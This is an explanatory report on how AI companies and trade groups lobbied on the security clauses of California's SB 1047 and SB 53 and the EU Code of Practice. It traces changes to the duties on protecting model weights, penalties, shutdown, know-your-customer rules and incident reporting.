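# Industry lobbying on security rules for frontier AI: SB 1047, SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice

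## What the three texts regulate and how lobbying on them can be traced

Between 2024 and 2026, California and the European Union wrote three sets of rules on how developers of the most capable AI models must guard those models against theft, tampering and unauthorised access. AI companies and trade groups tried to shape the rules through letters, consultation responses and private meetings. SB 1047 was a California bill that the legislature passed in August 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a month later. SB 53, a narrower California bill, became law in September 2025. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), published in July 2025, offers companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI.

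All three texts cover risk assessment and other safety matters as well as security, and much of the industry's opposition had nothing to do with protecting models from theft. It therefore takes some care to work out what companies wanted from the security clauses and whether they got it.

### Model weights and their thieves

An AI model is stored mostly as a very large set of numbers called weights, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defines a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. SB 53 has nearly the same definition.

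*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the research institute RAND, explains why such a copy is worth stealing. It drew on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. A thief avoids the cost of the computing power, data and research that go into training. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. To use a stolen model, the thief needs its architecture, which may be possible to infer from the weights, and enough computing power to run it, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The copy also runs outside the developer's monitoring and restrictions. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time, and arguably two: a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. None of this applies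 when a developer publishes the weights, since guarding one copy of a public file achieves nothing.

Companies can lose know-how as well as weights. In early 2023 an intruder got into an online forum where OpenAI staff discussed their work and took details about the design of the company's technology, according to press reports summarised in ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024). Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, treat know-how as a separate problem because a company can lock its weights on a few servers, whereas know-how sits in code, documents and people's heads and can escape in a short conversation.

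In distillation, a rival collects a model's answers and trains its own model on them, so that, as Just Security explains, a "student" learns to replicate a "teacher". In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, FBI and CISA accused six China-based firms of doing this to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). RAND lists this among its routes of attack, but the rival gets an imitation and never holds the original weights, so a rule about access to weights does not clearly cover distillation.

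RAND lists 38 ways to attack model weights, in nine categories, and attackers have already used the vast majority of them somewhere. They include exploiting unpatched software, stealing passwords, bribing staff and planting job candidates. Some are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. The experts disagreed about the more exotic methods but generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

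RAND sorts attackers by the resources they can put into a single operation, and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest attacker that a system at each level should stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough upper limit of one operation | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted attacks |
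| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an employee with far fewer resources but real access | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled staff |
| SL4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million, with state resources | State-sponsored groups, foreign intelligence agencies |
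| SL5 | The top such institutions in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion, with infrastructure decades in the making | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

The scale is still in use. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted it in July 2026, and the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, from May 2026, takes its name from the top level. The levels are cumulative and become more demanding quickly. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 four and SL5 eight. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 could not yet be achieved and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

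RAND's experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. This disagreement matters when drafting a law. SB 1047 referred to "advanced persistent threats", meaning skilled and well-resourced attackers, often states, that break into an organisation's systems and stay there. Most of these attackers belong at SL4 or SL5 on RAND's scale. A company can object in good faith to planning for them, and a few words in a law can determine whether it has to. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, RAND's lead author, Nevo, expects AI models themselves to strengthen adversaries with fewer resources.

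### Who wrote the texts and who decided

- April 2024: the California Senate's Judiciary Committee hears SB 1047 and passes it.
- 28 and 29 August 2024: the Assembly and then the Senate give the bill its final votes.
- 29 September 2024: Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
- About October 2024: the European Commission appoints independent experts to lead the drafting of the Code's Safety and Security chapter.
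- June 2025: a working group that Newsom convened after the veto publishes its final report.
- 10 July 2025: the Commission publishes the Code.
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53.

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, authored both California bills. The advocacy groups Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice sponsored both, joined by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund on SB 1047 and the Secure AI Project on SB 53. The version of SB 1047 described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's April analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), already put duties on both model developers and the firms that supply their computing power. But an author does not control a bill's wording alone. In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed its own amendments in its analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), including compulsory outside audits from 2028 and the removal of an exemption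 from some of the bill's duties. The trade groups opposing the bill are unlikely to have wanted either change.

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. Near the start of the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor, 2024), he notes that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. His stated objection was that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not anyone used it in a risky setting.

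Wiener then based SB 53 on the recommendations of Newsom's working group. Both bills set a threshold of 10^26 computing operations for training a model. SB 1047 added a second threshold, a training cost of more than $100 million, while most of SB 53's duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

The Code came about differently. Its chairs and vice-chairs describe nine months of work and several rounds of drafting, with feedback from companies, civil society and independent experts, in a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The chapter applies to models with systemic risk, the AI Act's category for the most capable general-purpose models. Under the Act, a model is presumed to be in this category if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure, though the chairs assumed that only 5 to 15 companies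 would fall under the chapter. The EU's AI Office and AI Board were responsible for formally approving the Code, and the Commission for adopting it, according to the Georgetown research centre CSET (2025). Each company then chose whether to sign. Signatories get a "presumption of conformity", which means regulators assume that a company following the Code is also complying with the Act.

These procedures gave lobbyists different options. A company that disliked SB 1047 could ask Newsom to veto the whole bill, including its security requirements. In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act already required cybersecurity and physical security for these models. Companies could argue over how the Code spelled out that duty, or decline to sign, but defeating the Code would not have removed the duty.

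### Four kinds of security clause

The three texts contain four kinds of security clause, and a company may accept one while fighting another.

- A duty to protect obliges a developer to have defences in place. SB 1047 contained such a duty, and the Code has one in the form of a commitment by its signatories.
- A duty to describe obliges a developer to publish an account of its defences. SB 53 relies on this, leaving the choice of defences largely to the developer.
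- A duty to report obliges a developer to tell the authorities when something goes wrong. SB 1047 allowed 72 hours to inform the Attorney General about, among other things, the theft of weights. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) allows 15 days to inform the state's Office of Emergency Services of a critical safety incident, and its definition of that term is narrower.
- A duty on compute providers falls on the operators of large computing clusters. SB 1047 would have made them identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, a know-your-customer rule of the sort that banks follow. SB 53 has no counterpart.

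The categories overlap somewhat. SB 1047 also required developers to publish a redacted version of their safety and security protocol, and SB 53 allows penalties against a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework. Still, it matters a great deal whether a company asked for weaker defences, less disclosure or a later deadline, though press reports might describe any of these as "watering down the security rules".

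### Matching requests to wording

Lobbyists can ask for particular words in a clause to be added, removed or changed, or they can oppose a text as a whole. In April 2024 the California Chamber of Commerce argued that AI safety was a matter for the federal government (CalChamber, 2024), an objection that applied equally to every line of SB 1047. OpenAI made a similar case in a letter that August and warned that companies would leave California (Fortune, 2024). A veto satisfies such opponents but doesn't show what they thought about specific requirements such as protecting model weights.

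Tracing a specific request takes four records: the clause before the request, the wording the organisation asked for, the clause afterwards, and the names of any others who asked for the same thing. The earlier version matters because organisations sometimes ask for what a draft already contains. If the clause later moves towards the requested wording, the request and the new text match in full or in part.

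A match does not prove that the request caused the change. Several organisations may have wanted the same change, including supporters of the bill. Legislators have their own reasons too. After the veto of SB 1047, Wiener had a strong incentive to narrow his next bill whether or not anyone wrote to him. A match can also reflect existing practice. In its findings for SB 53, the California Legislature describes published safety frameworks as something the major developers had already adopted voluntarily, and a law that requires what companies already do will tend to resemble what they ask for.

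Legislators occasionally say why they changed a text. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis *SB 53* (2025), lists thirteen ways amendments had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", including a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. This is much better evidence of influence than a match between a request and a change. But the list does not tie each change to the organisation that wanted it, and several trade groups were opposing the bill at once. Influence can also be missed, since a request that appears to have failed may have kept out something stricter.

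Silence is even harder to interpret. A company whose public letter doesn't mention a security clause may be content with the clause, but it may equally have raised it in a meeting, left it to a trade association, or judged that complaining about theft protection would look bad. A company that hopes to see the whole bill fail has little reason to edit one paragraph of it. A letter also responds to a particular version of the bill, so it doesn't cover wording that a committee added the following month.

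The public evidence for California is fairly extensive, including successive versions of each bill, committee analyses, the veto message, letters that companies or journalists released, and the positions that organisations registered with committees. Those positions are informative but give little detail. In September 2025 the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53 outright, while the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless amended, which implies that they wanted specific changes. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cautioned that some of these positions might be out of date, because the latest amendments had appeared only late the week before. Most of what companies told legislators or the governor's staff in private is unknown.

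The public record of lobbying on the Code is less complete. Its drafts are published, so readers can often see exactly when a security requirement was softened. But they may find no document showing who asked for the change, because most of the companies' written comments and most of what was said in meetings are not public. The chairs acknowledge feedback from companies and "difficult trade-offs" but do not attribute any change to a particular company.

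## SB 1047's duty to protect models from theft and tampering

Most of SB 1047's cybersecurity requirements for developers were in one sentence, section 22603(a)(1). The enrolled text, which both houses passed, required developers to put "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" in place before they began to train a covered model. The protections had to guard against unauthorised access to the model, misuse of it and unsafe changes to it. They also had to be appropriate to the risks, including the risk from advanced persistent threats.

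A developer therefore had to consider state-backed attackers when choosing its defences, but it did not have to guarantee that those defences would stop them. The bill's definition of an advanced persistent threat covered physical methods and deception as well as hacking, so a company probably could not have met the duty with software alone.

Several other requirements helped enforce the security duty. A developer's published safety and security protocol had to describe in detail how it would meet all its obligations under the bill. From 2026, an outside auditor would assess compliance with all of section 22603 each year, and the chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would sign a statement of compliance for the Attorney General. A company that wanted a lighter security duty could ask legislators to rewrite the sentence that imposed it or to weaken its enforcement. Anthropic's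 requests would have weakened enforcement while leaving the sentence unchanged.

### How the wording changed

Legislators amended SB 1047 ten times. The security sentence changed in two important ways over the summer of 2024.

| Version | What the developer had to prevent | What it had to protect | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 June | Unauthorised access, misuse and unsafe modification, including theft, accidental release or escape of the weights | Covered models, unless exempt | Appropriate to the risks, including advanced persistent threats |
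| Committee amendments, 18 June | Unauthorised access, misuse and unsafe post-training modification | All covered models, and derivatives the developer controls | Unchanged |
| 22 August and enrolled text | Unchanged | Unchanged | Reasonable, and appropriate to the same risks |

The sentence's earlier history is less clear. The Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the 20 March version mentioned unauthorised access, misuse and unsafe modification, but not theft or advanced persistent threats. This does not show that Wiener added them later, because the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also left advanced persistent threats out of its June summary, although the full text at the end of the same document includes them.

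In the 5 June version, the California Legislature specified that the protections should prevent "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, or inadvertent release or escape" of the weights from the developer's custody. The Assembly committee struck those words two weeks later. It explained its main amendments one by one, but it gave no reason for this deletion and did not name anyone who had asked for it. The deletion seems to be one of the "various language changes" that the committee said would clarify the bill.

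The shorter wording probably weakened the duty only slightly. A thief who breaks in and copies the weights has gained unauthorised access, so the duty still covered ordinary theft. It covered accidents less clearly. An engineer who uploads weights to a public folder by mistake has not gained unauthorised access to anything, although a prosecutor could reply that everyone who then downloaded the file had. The bill also kept the longer list, with theft and unauthorised access as separate items, in its definition of the incidents that developers had to report. A developer's lawyer could have argued from this that the Legislature had deliberately dropped theft from the duty to protect. But stopping people from taking the model seems an obvious purpose of protections against unauthorised access.

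In the same amendments, the committee also extended the duty to every derivative model the developer controls. Under the 5 June text, a "derivative model" included an unmodified copy, and most of the bill's requirements did not apply to derivatives. The committee noticed that a developer could train a model, copy it to different hardware and treat the copy as exempt. This would have been a serious gap, because a company that serves a model to many customers runs many copies of it, and a thief would need to steal only one. The duty still did not cover copies that other people had downloaded, which mattered to developers who publish their weights.

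The committee also removed an exemption, which extended the cybersecurity duty to every covered model. In the March version, a developer was exempt from the duty if it could determine before training that its model would have no hazardous capability, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. By June this had become the "limited duty exemption". The California Chamber of Commerce complained that nobody could use it, because a developer had to train a model to test it but could not train the model until it knew whether the exemption applied. The committee also found the exemption confusing, and thought that models above the bill's threshold should not escape its requirements altogether.

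As for tampering, the June amendments replaced "unsafe modification" with "unsafe post-training modifications". The new phrase suggests that the duty would not cover sabotage during training, such as planting corrupted data. But the definition suggests that it would, because the committee removed the words "after the completion of training", leaving a modification of the model's capabilities "by any means". The examples in the definition include fine-tuning, giving the model access to tools, and removing its safeguards against misuse, so developers would clearly have had to guard against an employee secretly removing those safeguards.

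### Who added "reasonable"

The committee's June text did not have the word "reasonable" in the cybersecurity sentence. The California Legislature had added it by 22 August, and the sentence did not change again before the final votes. According to LexBlog, the 22 August amendments apparently changed only the composition of the Board of Frontier Models, an oversight body that the bill would have created. If so, the Legislature added the word in the amendments of 3 July or 19 August.

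The second date is more likely, because that is when the bill's text incorporated changes Wiener had announced on 15 August, which replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explained the change in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. He wrote that developers cannot foresee every harm, and that reasonable care, the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation, is the most common standard in existing liability law. He did not mention the cybersecurity sentence. Whoever redrafted the bill may have changed that sentence only to match the rest.

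Nobody is on record asking for the word there. Anthropic did not request it in its July letter, and it was almost certainly already in the bill when OpenAI wrote on 21 August.

It would have helped developers somewhat. The earlier sentence already asked only for protections "appropriate in light of the risks", which no court would have read as a demand for perfect security. But a company that had lost its weights to a foreign intelligence service could have argued more easily that it had acted reasonably despite the theft. RAND's judgement in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 would have supported that defence.

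The amended bill also listed factors for courts to consider when assessing reasonable care, including whether a developer's protocol was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of companies with comparably powerful models. The cybersecurity sentence refers to reasonable protections rather than reasonable care, but a court would probably have made the same comparison. This would have put much more pressure on a developer whose security lagged behind its rivals' than on an industry in which everyone's security was weak, although none of the factors was conclusive.

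### Opponents' silence on the clause

OpenAI's letter of 21 August 2024, from its chief strategy officer Jason Kwon to Wiener, does not discuss section 22603(a)(1) or the protection of model weights. Kwon argued for federal regulation on grounds of national security and competition with China. He gave the example of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons risks, where he thought federal agencies had expertise that California would have to compete for. Foreign theft of AI models would have supported his argument at least as well, and he could easily have raised it by citing the bill's reference to advanced persistent threats.

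Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision of the bill, which is almost right. Kwon named the safety and security protocols, the Attorney General's powers and the Board of Frontier Models, but he objected to a state having such responsibilities and did not complain about what the protocols had to contain. Nothing in the letter suggests that OpenAI disliked the bill's cybersecurity clause or would have supported SB 1047 with a different one.

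The Assembly committee quoted the California Chamber of Commerce on the limited duty exemption and on the requirement that developers be able to shut models down. In the second passage, the Chamber argued that liability "should rest with the user who intended to do harm", since a developer could not foresee or block every misuse. Applied to a stolen model, the same principle would make the thief liable and leave the developer with little legal reason to prevent the theft. But the Chamber was writing about models that developers release on purpose, and it may well have accepted a different rule for models they did not intend to release.

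Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also opposed the bill. It is unclear whether any of them, or Microsoft, asked legislators to change the cybersecurity sentence.

### Anthropic's proposal to wait for harm

Anthropic did not mention the cybersecurity sentence either, but it asked for a change that would have greatly altered the sentence's effect. In a letter of 23 July 2024 to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, the company said it did not support SB 1047 as it stood but promised to support it if legislators adopted all of its amendments.

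Anthropic's main objection was to pre-harm enforcement, in which the state acts against a developer for inadequate precautions before any harm has occurred. It argued that AI safety was too young a field for this. Its own safety policy, the first in the industry, was less than a year old. The company's leaders had spent months drafting the policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. Anthropic also argued that state agencies with no experience of building frontier models might be wrong about what prevents a catastrophe, and companies would then have to spend money on the wrong things.

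Under Anthropic's alternative, anyone developing a model that cost more than $100 million to train would have to write and publish a safety and security protocol, but the company would decide what to put in it. Before any harm, the state could act on only three grounds:

- The developer had failed to write, publish or implement a protocol.
- The developer had made materially false statements about its protocol.
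- There was an imminent, catastrophic risk to public safety.

If there were a catastrophe, meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage, a court would consider the quality of the protocol in deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care. A developer whose protocol fell short of best practice would share liability if the shortcoming materially contributed to the catastrophe, even if someone else carried out the attack.

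Anthropic did not ask legislators to delete the cybersecurity duty, which was separate from the protocol. But the state could have sued only on the three grounds, and poor cybersecurity was not among them. For most purposes, then, the state could have enforced only what a company had promised in its protocol. If a protocol promised that two people would have to approve any access to the weights, and the company then let engineers log in alone, the state could have sued because the company had failed to implement its own protocol. If the protocol had promised very little, the state could have done nothing until the danger was imminent.

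The threat of liability after a catastrophe was supposed to make up for this. Anthropic argued that a laptop manufacturer cannot stop a terrorist from using its product to plan an attack, whereas an AI developer can, at least in principle, train a model to refuse. The comparison works for customers who misuse a model through the developer's own service, but less well for thieves, who can retrain a stolen copy until it stops refusing. The most important precaution against thieves is to guard the weights, and under Anthropic's scheme a developer would be liable for neglecting this only if a catastrophe followed and investigators could trace it to the stolen copy, which might take years. A company deciding whether to buy expensive defences could easily discount such a distant risk.

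Developers have commercial reasons to protect a model that cost over $100 million, but Anthropic itself wrote that the private sector lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks and that regulation should give companies reasons to invest in "safety and security".

Anthropic's argument that the field was immature is also stronger for some precautions than for others. In 2024 there was no agreed method for testing whether a model could help make a biological weapon. Cybersecurity is a much older field, and the state could have required SL1 and SL2 without guessing, because RAND's experts largely agreed on them. Anthropic had a better case for letting companies experiment at the higher levels.

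### Penalties before and after August

Anthropic told Wicks that the state could sue developers "for large penalties, even if no actual harm has occurred". The 5 June text allowed injunctions and similar orders only in response to death, injury, harm to property, theft of property or an imminent threat to public safety, but it put no such condition on civil penalties. From January 2026, a developer could therefore have faced a penalty for inadequate cybersecurity alone.

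When Anthropic wrote, the latest published version of the bill was dated 3 July. That version evidently still lacked the condition, because Calvin presented it as a new concession in August. Anthropic therefore described the penalties correctly, but it did not mention that the June text had already put some limits on court orders.

Anthropic was also right that developers had to "consider" guidance that agencies had not yet written, but this requirement was fairly mild. The 5 June text had required developers to implement such guidance, and the Assembly committee reduced this to a duty to consider it.

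In March the Senate Judiciary Committee described a maximum penalty of 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30 percent for a later one. In the 5 June text, legislators kept these percentages but applied them only to the cost of the computing power used in training. They valued that power at average market prices for cloud computing, so a company that trained cheaply on its own chips would not have faced a lower maximum.

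Section 22606 of the enrolled bill uses the same formula. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the cap is $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one. Because of the bill's cost threshold, these are close to the lowest caps for a newly trained model. At $500 million of computing power, the caps rise to $50 million and $150 million. The bill sets no overall ceiling for developers, so three violations involving the $100 million model could have cost a company up to $70 million. The Attorney General could also seek damages, including punitive damages, and legal fees.

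In August Wiener kept the percentages and added the condition Anthropic had said was missing. The Attorney General could now seek a penalty only if the violation had caused death, bodily harm, harm to property, or "theft or misappropriation of property", or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

### Whether stolen weights count as stolen property

A thief might copy a developer's weights because the developer neglected its defences, but not yet have used the copy to hurt anyone. If the weights count as property under section 22606, the developer could still have faced a penalty, and Wiener's August concession weakened the security duty fairly little. If they do not, the state would usually have had to wait until the thief did something worse before it could seek a penalty.

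There is a good case that stolen model weights count under section 22606. The California Legislature used the words "theft" and "misappropriation" for model weights in its definition of reportable incidents, and it used the same two words in section 22606. The June text had mentioned only "theft of property". "Misappropriation", which lawyers commonly use for the taking of trade secrets, was added later. Section 22606 covers bodily harm only to "another human", but it does not require the property to belong to another person. The Legislature also instructed courts to construe the whole act liberally to achieve its purposes, one of which was plainly to keep dangerous models out of the wrong hands.

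On the other side, the list in section 22606 seems to cover injuries to the public, and it may seem odd to fine a company for being robbed. The history of the phrase gives this reading some support. In the 5 June text, legislators described a dangerous autonomous model as one that might cause bodily harm to another human or "the theft of, or harm to, property". They meant theft by a model, and the similar words in the penalty section may have had the same meaning. Elsewhere in the bill, legislators used the term "model weights" when they meant weights.

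The broader reading seems somewhat stronger based on the bill's wording alone. Fining a company whose model was stolen can also make sense, because the theft of a dangerous model puts other people at risk. A court could have ruled either way, but Newsom vetoed the bill, so no court had to decide.

On the narrower reading, the Attorney General would have had to show that the theft itself posed an imminent threat to public safety. This might have been easy if a terrorist group had taken a model known to be able to help with a biological weapon, but it would have been much harder if a rival company had taken a model whose dangers nobody had established. Tampering raises a similar difficulty on either reading, because an employee who strips a model of its safeguards has not necessarily stolen anything. The state would then have needed to show some other harm or an imminent threat.

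The table compares what the state could have done about inadequate cybersecurity under three sets of rules.

| Event | 5 June text | Anthropic's July proposal | Enrolled text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak defences come to light before anyone exploits them | Penalty | Nothing, if the company had followed its protocol and been honest about it | Injunction; penalty only if there is an imminent threat |
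| A thief copies the weights but has not used them | Penalty | Action if the company broke its protocol or misrepresented it, or if catastrophe is imminent | Injunction; penalty if weights are property or there is an imminent threat |
| A thief uses the copy to cause mass casualties | Penalty and damages | Shared liability, if a flaw in the protocol contributed materially | Penalty and damages, if the violation caused the harm |

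### What Anthropic got

In a letter of 21 August 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Newsom that the amended bill was "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". He thought its benefits likely outweighed its drawbacks, though he was not certain. He did not mention the cybersecurity sentence.

Several of the August changes closely match Anthropic's July requests. Wiener cut the Frontier Model Division, a new state agency that Anthropic had wanted to eliminate, from the bill and removed the references to perjury. He also made the quality of a developer's protocol relevant to whether the developer had taken reasonable care. Anthropic had suggested that anyone who fine-tuned a covered model should become its developer only if they spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning, or 10 percent of the original model's cost if that was higher. Wiener adopted the $10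 million figure.

The many specific matches make it very likely that Anthropic influenced the package. Its influence on the new condition on penalties is less clear. Calvin attributed that change to "stakeholder concerns about premature enforcement" and credited conversations with industry, academics and open-source developers in general, so others had probably raised the same objection.

Amodei still had two worries about pre-harm enforcement, and both applied to cybersecurity. Auditors would check compliance with every requirement in the bill, under binding rules from the state's Government Operations Agency. He feared that the audits might stray from the bill's core safety aims if the state handled this badly. The Attorney General could also seek an injunction to enforce any part of the bill before harm had occurred, which Amodei called "a vector for overreach".

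However, he wrote that if the law required only transparency, companies could announce "very weak safety and security practices" and face nothing worse than public disapproval. He preferred stronger incentives, such as liability for catastrophes or insurance rules, and thought more prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two or three years, once best practices were better established.

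The injunction would have been the state's main tool against a developer that protected its model weights poorly but had not yet had them stolen. Calvin played down the risk of overuse, noting that under existing California law courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. Weak protection of model weights might have met that test better than most violations of the bill, because a developer has no reliable way to recover every copy of stolen weights.

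## SB 1047's rules on compute customers, shutdown, incident reports and deletion of weights

Companies said little in public about SB 1047's cybersecurity sentence but a good deal about four provisions around it. These covered customers who rent large amounts of computing power, a developer's ability to shut down its models, reports of thefts and other incidents, and court orders to delete a model. Anthropic asked for changes to all of them except the shutdown rule. The trade coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) attacked all of them except, apparently, the reporting deadline.

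### The know-your-customer rule

Section 22604 applied to anyone operating a computing cluster with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, the smallest such cluster would need about twelve days to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold for a covered model. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to record the customer's identity, contact details, means of payment and business purpose. It also had to log the IP addresses the customer connected from, keep its records for seven years and give them to the state on request. The rule mattered most to developers that rented computing power and to the firms they rented it from, because a company that trained on its own chips had no customer to identify.

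The rule would have done little to stop someone who had stolen a finished model, because running or retraining a model takes far less computing power than training one from scratch. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) cited OpenAI's claim that a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 extra training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. According to leaked figures, GPT-4 was originally trained on 13 trillion tokens. A thief could probably have stripped a stolen model of its safeguards without using enough computing power to trigger section 22604. The rule was likely to catch only people training a powerful model of their own.

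In the 5 June text, the operator had to assess whether a customer intended to "deploy" a covered model, and to check the customer's information once a year. The committee narrowed the assessment by changing "deploy" to "train", which is easier to judge from the size of an order. It also made the operator repeat its checks before each large use by a returning customer, which would have meant more work.

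In July Anthropic asked legislators to delete all of section 22604, saying that it duplicated "existing federal requirements" and had nothing to do with the safety of developers. It did not name the requirements, but probably meant a rule the US Commerce Department had proposed in January 2024 that would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained certain large models. That rule was still a proposal, and it covered only foreign customers, whereas section 22604 covered all customers. The Commerce Department had not finalised the federal rule when President Biden left office in January 2025, and President Trump then revoked the executive order that had called for the reports on large models.

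The trade coalition objected on grounds of privacy and competition. CalChamber's *Floor Alert*, which urged legislators on 23 August to vote against the bill, said the rule violated customers' privacy and security and might drive them away from US-based cloud providers. CalChamber (2024) repeated the objection in a letter to Newsom on 6 September on behalf of 14 organisations, and called the requirements "industry-killing".

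The coalition's privacy objection seems exaggerated. A customer who spends $100 million on computing power cannot reasonably expect to stay anonymous, and a cloud provider would presumably want a name, a telephone number and a means of payment anyway. A better privacy argument, which the coalition did not spell out, is that a developer might reasonably dislike giving a state office access to seven years of records showing when it trained its models and for what purpose.

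Both of the coalition's papers also quoted two phrases that the committee had removed from the bill in June. The coalition complained that operators would have to predict whether a customer intended to "deploy" a covered model, and that the bill required a kill switch for use "in the event of an emergency".

By 22 August, the California Legislature had added a paragraph on personal data, which neither paper mentioned. It allowed operators to impose reasonable requirements on customers so that operators could avoid collecting personal information they would not otherwise collect. For example, an operator could require a company to provide corporate contact details instead of an employee's name. This addressed part of the coalition's complaint, but it was optional for operators and did not change the list of information they had to obtain.

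The Legislature also cut the penalties for operators. In the 3 July text, an operator that broke the rule could face the same penalty as a developer, which for a first violation involving a $100 million training run meant up to $10 million. The enrolled text capped the penalty at $50,000 for a first violation, or 0.05% of the price of a $100 million compute order, and at $100,000 for each later one, with a limit of $10 million for related violations. Unlike the penalties for developers, these did not depend on any harm, so the state could have fined a cloud provider for poor record-keeping alone.

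It is unclear who asked for either change. Calvin mentioned neither in his overview of the August amendments. LexBlog reported that the amendments narrowed the cloud computing provisions, but this could refer to the removal of a separate rule requiring cloud providers to publish uniform prices. In Anthropic's letter to Newsom on 21 August, Amodei still listed the know-your-customer rule among the issues that legislators had not addressed, although he expected the burden to be manageable if the state applied the rule sensibly.

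### Full shutdown and open release

SB 1047 required developers to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown" of a covered model. This worried developers who publish their weights, because they cannot switch off a copy that someone else has downloaded.

An early version of the definition of full shutdown covered all copies of a model on computers in the custody of "a person", which could have meant anyone. In early June, Wiener limited it to computers held by the original developer or the operator of a computing cluster. The blogger thezvi, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, welcomed this as clarifying what he believed the bill had always meant. The same amendments excluded models obtained under a licence open to anyone on standard terms. According to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, supporters of open models had feared that only closed models could comply.

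CalChamber told the Assembly committee that the duty would still impede developers' "ability to open-source their models", and that the exclusion was hard to interpret and "altogether insufficient". The committee then simplified the definition of a full shutdown to mean stopping the training of a covered model, the model itself, and all derivatives controlled by the developer. Because an unmodified copy counted as a derivative, developers no longer had to be able to stop copies that other people had downloaded. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that a developer could build the shutdown capability into its hardware, and that downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch".

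The committee quoted CalChamber's objection and presented the amendment as a response, which is fairly good evidence that CalChamber influenced the text. But the committee also noted that the requirement had caused "constant consternation" among open-source developers.

The committee had left the words "a covered model" without mentioning control, so a developer could still have argued that the shutdown duty was too broad. By 22 August the Legislature had changed the phrase to "a covered model controlled by a developer" and had told developers to take into account the risk that a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

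The coalition kept opposing what it called kill switches, but for different reasons. In August, CalChamber grouped them with the know-your-customer rule as a threat to cloud customers. It still argued that the bill would prevent companies from publishing the weights of large models, but it now blamed the liability rules. In its example, a third party fine-tunes a published model on data about chemical or biological weapons, and the original developer is liable for the result. This suggests that the coalition no longer considered the shutdown duty a serious obstacle to open release, although it never said so.

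The narrower definition also meant that a developer would not have needed to be able to shut down a stolen copy of its model, because it does not control a thief's copy. The 5 June definition arguably included a stolen copy running on a rented cluster, but the developer probably could not have switched it off. The cluster's operator could have, and section 22604 would have required it to be able to shut down the machines on which a very large customer trained or ran its models. Deleting that section, as Anthropic wanted, would also have removed this safeguard.

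### Seventy-two hours to report an incident

The bill required a developer to report an "artificial intelligence safety incident" within 72 hours of learning of it, or of learning facts that gave it a reasonable belief that one had occurred. An incident had to demonstrably increase the risk of a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. Incidents included the theft, accidental release or escape of model weights, unauthorised access to them, and a critical failure of the controls that limit who can modify a model.

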